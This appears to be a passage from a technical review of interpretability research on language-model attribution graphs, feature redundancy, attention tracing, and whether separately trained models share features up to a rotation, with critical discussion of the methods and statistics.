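Interventions on rhyming couplets had mixed results. In the larger models' graphs, features marking the approaching end of the second line made the model attend to the end of the first, which brought rhyme features forward from there. When researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those of another couplet, the largest models produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 percent. The rhyme features therefore influence the final word.

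To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the second line a model had written under this steering. If the model had been preparing for the new rhyme, this truncated line should have made that rhyme easier to produce than the original line did. It made no difference, so the steering had changed the wording but not in a way that suited the new rhyme. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, Lindsey and colleagues had changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. Two models can therefore both form rhyme features on the same kind of prompt without both planning the line.

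### How often the predictions hold

Case studies are a poor guide to how reliable the graphs are in general. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes.

Ameisen and colleagues ran a broader test on 20 prompts. They ablated (removed the contribution of) every feature in each graph and recorded how much the activation of each later feature changed relative to its original value. They compared these changes with the ablated feature's total influence on the later one through all paths in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph's ranking of the effects matched the true one exactly and 0 that the two were unrelated. In a similar test of effects on the output, total influence was a better predictor than the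 direct edge alone, which was better than the feature's activation.

A correlation of 0.72 is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the graph predicts the size of an effect. Some of the agreement also follows from how the experiments are set up. They hold attention patterns fixed, along with MLP outputs over a range of layers, so a feature that reads within that range receives the source's change through the same linear paths used to calculate the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say that such direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed".

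In the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", we may therefore learn very little from the weakening of "Texas". The effects on "say Austin" and on the answer are informative, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as their most important evidence.

The researchers also had a lot of freedom in the case studies. They usually changed whole groups of features, tried several ranges of layers, and reported the range with the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often too weak to change the answer, so they used negative multiples of the original activation. In a circuit for completing an acronym, suppressing one group had only a minor effect on the answer at a multiple of −1, and they had to use −5 to see a clear effect. These choices make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. However, Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups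 before they measured the effects, and the correlation test used the same three-layer range relative to each feature's layer.

A stricter test is to make the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compare how their residual streams respond. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared difference of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times their squared length, so the replacement model's response is roughly the right size but about 37 degrees off in direction.

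The errors compounded over later layers. The direction of the predicted change got gradually worse, while its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is the cause, since the original model rescales the stream after a change and the replacement model does not. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines, so the problem isn't specific to features that span layers. A graph's predictions are therefore more trustworthy a few layers after an intervention than many layers after it, although traces are often interesting because they follow a long chain of steps.

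### Most single features can be removed without effect

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) tested ways of finding the CLT features that matter for a task, using the open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One method replaced the value of one feature at a time and measured the effect on the output. In Gemma, an average prompt had 5,190 active features, counting each token position separately, and replacing the value had an effect for only about 185 of them. In Llama, it had an effect for about 255 of 4,188.

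Chen and colleagues attribute this to redundancy between features and to other features compensating for the change. Some of the zeros may also have a simpler cause. If the new value comes from a contrasting prompt, as in ordinary activation patching, patching a feature that is equally active on both prompts changes nothing.

Still, many features that seem irrelevant one at a time matter together. The researchers compared single replacement with a gradient score, which applies attribution patching to each feature's write vectors. They kept only the top-scoring features and measured the KL divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original model's. The table gives the results for Llama on sentences where the model has to name the person receiving an object.

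| Features kept per prompt | Chosen by single replacement | Chosen by gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| 200 | 1.22 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| 800 | 1.13 | 0.22 |

Single replacement is competitive for the first 50 features but soon stops helping. Once none of the remaining features has a measurable effect by this measure, the rest are chosen at random. Selecting features by gradient score continues to reduce the disagreement well past that point.

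Chen and colleagues also measured how pairs of features interact by subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect. A positive result means the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate ones. The result was 0.156 for a feature active on tokens beginning with J and a later feature for given names. It was −0.375 for the J feature and one specific to "Jacob", which suggests the two carry much of the same information.

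Because features can be redundant, a node may belong in the graph even if ablating it alone changes nothing, which is a good reason to test groups of nodes. But a successful group test doesn't show that every member contributes, and it needs a random group of the same size for comparison. Redundancy also means that a feature's attribution doesn't measure how much the output would drop without that feature. Some of the redundancy may come from the dictionary rather than the model, since a CLT can split one concept into overlapping features that substitute for each other. GPT-2-style models also partly compensated when Oskin removed neurons, which suggests that dictionaries don't cause all of the redundancy.

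### Why the model attended where it did

Some graphs fail because the important step is in the attention pattern, which the method holds fixed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. These edges are correct but unhelpful, because they don't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

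The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features on the tokens of option B, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. Before an attention head turns its scores into weights, the score between a query position q (the token looking for information) and a key position k (a token it might attend to) is

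score(q, k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Suppose a dictionary describes x_q as a sum of feature directions v_i with activations a_i, and x_k as a sum of directions v_j with activations b_j. Multiplying out gives

score(q, k) = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms from biases and errors

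The attention score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the features at either position when those at the other are fixed. It is a sum of terms, each for a pair of features, one at each position. For example, if a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3, and v_iᵀ W_QK v_j is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Rotating the residual stream leaves every term unchanged, because W_QK becomes Q W_QK Qᵀ and the rotations cancel.

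The researchers also had to work out which heads carry each edge. The number of routes through attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. The researchers avoided this problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The drawback is that attributions through MLP blocks lose the linearity that transcoders provide.

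In the traces for "Aunt Sally", some heads first carried "Aunt" forward to the "Sally" token, which gave that token a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to "Sally" because their queries matched features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of the relevant heads, about 3 to 10 percent of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to change so many heads partly because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

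In the multiple-choice case, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of the right option. When the model had to say whether a banana is yellow, some heads responded to a match between the fruit and the colour, and others to a mismatch, whereas Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

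These attributions explain a head's scores, but not all of its attention pattern. A head divides its attention among positions according to their relative scores, so it may attend to one token because the other tokens have low scores. The researchers can inspect the negative terms at those other positions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

### Error nodes and missing features

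Kamath and colleagues could not work out how the "correct answer" features arise from the question, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. An error node has no incoming edges, so any path traced back to it stops there.

The problem is worst on unusual text, because a dictionary is trained on typical text. The scrambled request for malware is an extreme case. In the multi-organisation replication, error nodes often blocked the important circuits in open models too.

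Another gap, which is harder to notice, is that a standard graph contains only active features. Sometimes a model's behavior depends on a feature having been suppressed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features. If the model invents an answer about someone it doesn't know, the reason may be that the "can't answer" features stayed inactive, but the graph for that answer has no node for them.

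To capture features that are inactive on a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and included any feature active on either. This works when a researcher can write a second prompt that activates the missing feature. Checking every inactive feature is impractical because there are tens of millions of them. One proposal is to look for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed, but the redundancy that Chen and colleagues found suggests that this would miss any feature suppressed by several others at once.

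## Whether separately trained models share features up to a rotation

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of work, so it would help if a circuit found in one model could be reused in another. But there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same coordinates. Suppose the write vector of a "Texas" feature and the read vector of a "say Austin" feature are both (1, 0) in one model and both (0, 1) in a second. The read-write product is 1 inside each model, but the product of the first model's write vector and the second model's read vector is 0. If we first rotate the write vector by 90 degrees, the product is 1 again.

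McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that separately trained transformers with the same architecture differ roughly by a rotation. If so, a single matrix could map any feature from one model to the other.

### Fitting a rotation between two models

McCann tested the idea on models of two sizes. The smaller ones have two layers and about 104,000 parameters. They take sequences of brackets as input and output how deeply the brackets are nested and whether they match. The larger ones are nine public versions of Pythia-70m, a 71-million-parameter language model, each trained from a different random seed.

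To compare models A and B, McCann ran both on the same text and recorded their stream vectors at one place in the network. Let X_A and X_B be the matrices of these vectors, with one row per token and the average subtracted. The Procrustes fit finds the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

‖X_B R − X_A‖²

The solution comes from a standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition. If X_BᵀX_A = UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ.

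McCann then applied model A's SAE to model B's vectors, with and without the rotation. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average vector, and negative for anything worse than that. McCann also ran the same SAE on both models' vectors and measured how closely each feature's activations correlated between the two models. The table gives the range across seven places in the Pythia models.

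| Measure | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Average correlation of a feature's activations | 0.009 to 0.075 | 0.252 to 0.437 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 to 8.3% | 15.1 to 50.8% |

Rotation similarly raised explained variance in the bracket models, from below zero to between 0.976 and 0.990. An SAE from one model therefore reconstructs another model's vectors poorly until we rotate them. After rotation it reconstructs them well, but most of its features still respond to the text differently in the two models.

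### What good reconstruction leaves open

These results are compatible because explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds model B's rotated vectors, not whether they match model A's vectors on the same text. A high score is therefore evidence that the models share a space, but not that they share features. For example, suppose a stream has two dimensions, and an SAE has features for left, right, up and down. The SAE can rebuild any vector in the plane, so it would score 1 on a second model even if that model's concepts lay along the diagonals.

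In one of McCann's controls, random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the bracket models' activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98, although they contained no features from any model. McCann included this control to show how badly the unrotated vectors did, but it also means that R could produce most of the recovery just by lining up the directions in which the two models' activations vary most.

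The correlation of activations is a better test of shared features, and its results are weaker. McCann applied the same SAE to both models, so the shortfall can't come from the mismatch that Paulo and Belrose found between two SAEs trained on one model, which can share only 30 percent of their features. McCann attributes it to a smaller difference between the models that no rotation can remove. The quality of the SAEs may also matter, since McCann used only 65,536 tokens to train and evaluate the Pythia ones.

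Another McCann result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and compared the SAEs' write vectors without rotating them. In the middle layers, the average cosine between a feature and its best match was 0.91 to 0.93. If one model's features were randomly rotated copies of the other's, we would expect about 0.16, given 4,096 features in 512 dimensions. McCann suggests that the write vectors agree while the read vectors are rotated, but rotating the residual stream would rotate both.

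The SAEs may instead have started from the same random weights and changed little during training. Two studies show that good reconstruction doesn't rule this out. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that, on a small arithmetic transformer, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while agreement between SAEs with different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* finds that, with limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while write vectors agree barely more than random vectors do.

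Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence for shared features in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*. They found high correlations between individual SAE features from different models, and even greater similarity between groups of features with related meanings, such as emotions. They call the features "weakly universal" because the match is only partial.

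### Are the rotations random?

McCann also claims that R looks like a draw from the Haar distribution, the uniform distribution over all rotations. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum post about the work, McCann asks readers to scrutinise this claim in particular.

There is good reason to expect separately trained models to share features roughly up to a rotation. Random initial weights usually favour no direction in the residual stream, and plain gradient descent treats all directions alike. Under those conditions, every rotation between two models would be equally likely. Adam, however, favours particular coordinates, so models trained with it should depart somewhat from this pattern.

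McCann first measured how far R is from the identity matrix I:

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

Here d is the number of dimensions, and tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries, which is close to zero for a random rotation. With 512 dimensions, the expected distance is √1,024 = 32, and McCann's average was 31.99. McCann then compared R's eigenvalues, which describe the angles of its rotation, with those of random rotations. A standard test for differences between distributions gave a p-value of about 1.000 for each of 56 rotations.

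Both checks can miss a great deal of structure. A matrix that moves every coordinate one place along and the last coordinate to the front would pass both, because its diagonal entries are all zero and its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around a circle. McCann ruled out a simple reordering because R was not close to any, but other structured rotations could also pass.

A high p-value means the test found no difference, not that the rotations are random. If the test's assumptions held, 56 random rotations would give p-values spread between 0 and 1. The observed p-values are all near 1, probably because the test assumes independent values, whereas the eigenvalues of a random rotation are more evenly spaced than independent values.

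The fit also determines R reliably only in directions where the activations vary enough. In the first half of Oskin's 12-layer models, the stream effectively used only about 25 of its 768 dimensions. If the Pythia models are similar, much of R may be determined by noise, and it would then look random however the models are related.

Sweeney found some evidence of the departure expected from Adam. For separately pretrained models, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, no reordering and sign-flipping of all the coordinates matched one model to the other on new text. But 0.5 to 3.1 percent of coordinates had a partner in the other model that stayed the same across sets of prompts. When the two coordinates in a pair had opposite signs, interventions carried over only if Sweeney flipped the sign.

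Looking for unusually large entries in R would test McCann's rotations more directly. In a random 512-by-512 rotation, a typical entry is about 0.04 in size and the largest is about 0.2. An entry near 1 or −1 would mean that one coordinate in the first model corresponds to one coordinate in the second.

### Moving steering vectors between models

McCann built steering vectors by averaging the stream over two contrasting sets of inputs and subtracting one average from the other, then added these vectors to other models without rotating them. In five bracket models that shared the same fixed input and output weights, there were three outcomes:

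- A vector for nesting depth worked about as well in the other models as in its own.
- A vector that suppressed the signal for an invalid sequence needed about four times the strength.
- A vector for closing brackets disturbed the other models more than its own, by a factor of 8.4 at one strength.

McCann's explanation is that the shared output weights fix the direction for depth, while the direction for closing brackets can differ between models.

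McCann calls the last outcome "inverted" and reports it for all three vectors tested in Pythia, where the models share no weights. These vectors changed the other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. But KL divergence measures only the size of a change, so the result doesn't show that the vectors had the opposite effect. A random rotation in 512 dimensions would also leave a vector nearly perpendicular to its original direction, not reversed. The unrotated vectors may disrupt the other models simply because they match none of those models' features.

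McCann recommends rotating the vectors by R first as a remedy, but the forum post lists the expected improvement as a prediction, not a result.

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used fitted affine maps, rather than rotations, to transfer features between models of different sizes. Transferred steering vectors and probes recovered the expected performance. Starting a large model's SAE from one transferred from a smaller model could also halve the compute needed to train it. However, features for meaning and features for text structure transferred noticeably differently, so a map that works well on average may still be poor for a particular feature.

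### Aligned outputs, unaligned concepts

Aligning two models' outputs doesn't necessarily align the concepts they use internally. Oskin aligned two of the 125-million-parameter models, trained from different seeds, by their output directions, with an R² of 0.81. Their concept directions were still 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for a random orientation. Repeating the measurement within one model gave a difference of only about 20 degrees, so measurement error doesn't explain the difference between the models.

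The two models are not exact rotated copies of each other, because the rotation that aligns their outputs does not also align their concepts. Their concepts could still be similar. The unembedding mostly ignores the directions that represent the concepts, so fitting a rotation to the outputs does little to determine how those directions should be rotated. A separate rotation fitted to the concepts might match them much better.

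Oskin also trained models with a fixed rotation inserted halfway through the network. A penalty pushed the first half's contents away from the output directions and the second half's towards them. Twenty-five runs with thirteen different rotations averaged 0.263 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 0.266 for the usable ordinary models. The average leaves out two other runs, one that diverged and one that Oskin stopped early. The choice of rotation therefore made little difference to quality, but similar quality doesn't show that the models learned the same features.

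In another experiment, Oskin picked a random basis in advance and trained models to keep the stream's coordinates in that basis nearly uncorrelated through the first half of the network. Seven of eight runs succeeded, and those models predicted text only slightly worse. Oskin suggests that models trained in a shared basis would be directly comparable. But keeping the coordinates uncorrelated doesn't determine which concept goes with which coordinate, so two models could still arrange their concepts differently.

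### Comparing circuits between models

A map fitted between two models is more convincing evidence of shared features if the second model can use the mapped states. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, using models that had each learned a single language from separate text. They fitted a rotation on pairs of translated sentences, then applied it to a different task, completing factual sentences about capital cities. When they replaced a German model's internal state with a rotated state from an English model, the German model usually switched to the English model's answer. This worked almost as well as replacing states within a single model, and the result held for five target languages.

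Zhou and colleagues also tried more flexible maps, which had lower reconstruction error than the rotation but were worse at matching sentences with their translations. This is another reason not to judge a map by reconstruction error alone.

The patching result shows that the German model can use the English model's state, but it doesn't show that the two models reach the answer by the same steps, since the state may already contain the answer. McCann's bracket models provide a small test of the steps. After aligning pairs of models as closely as possible, McCann replaced each of ten components with its average output and measured the damage. The effects in paired models correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69, even though the models behaved almost identically and shared their input and output weights. Ten components is a small sample, and the alignment may have paired some attention heads wrongly,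 but the result suggests that models can do the same task while dividing the work differently among their components.

Raw directions are a reasonable starting point for carrying features between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Sweeney found that 96 to 100 percent of coordinates kept their positions in such families. To carry a feature between separately trained models, a researcher needs a map fitted at the layers in question and tested on new text, preferably also by intervention.

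We can also compare circuits without a map between the models, by pairing features according to when they are active and what changing them does. The Dallas circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B can be compared this way because changing the "Texas" group in either model produces the capitals of other states. Once the features are paired, we can compare the share of "say Austin" that comes from "Texas" in each graph, because that share doesn't depend on either model's coordinates.
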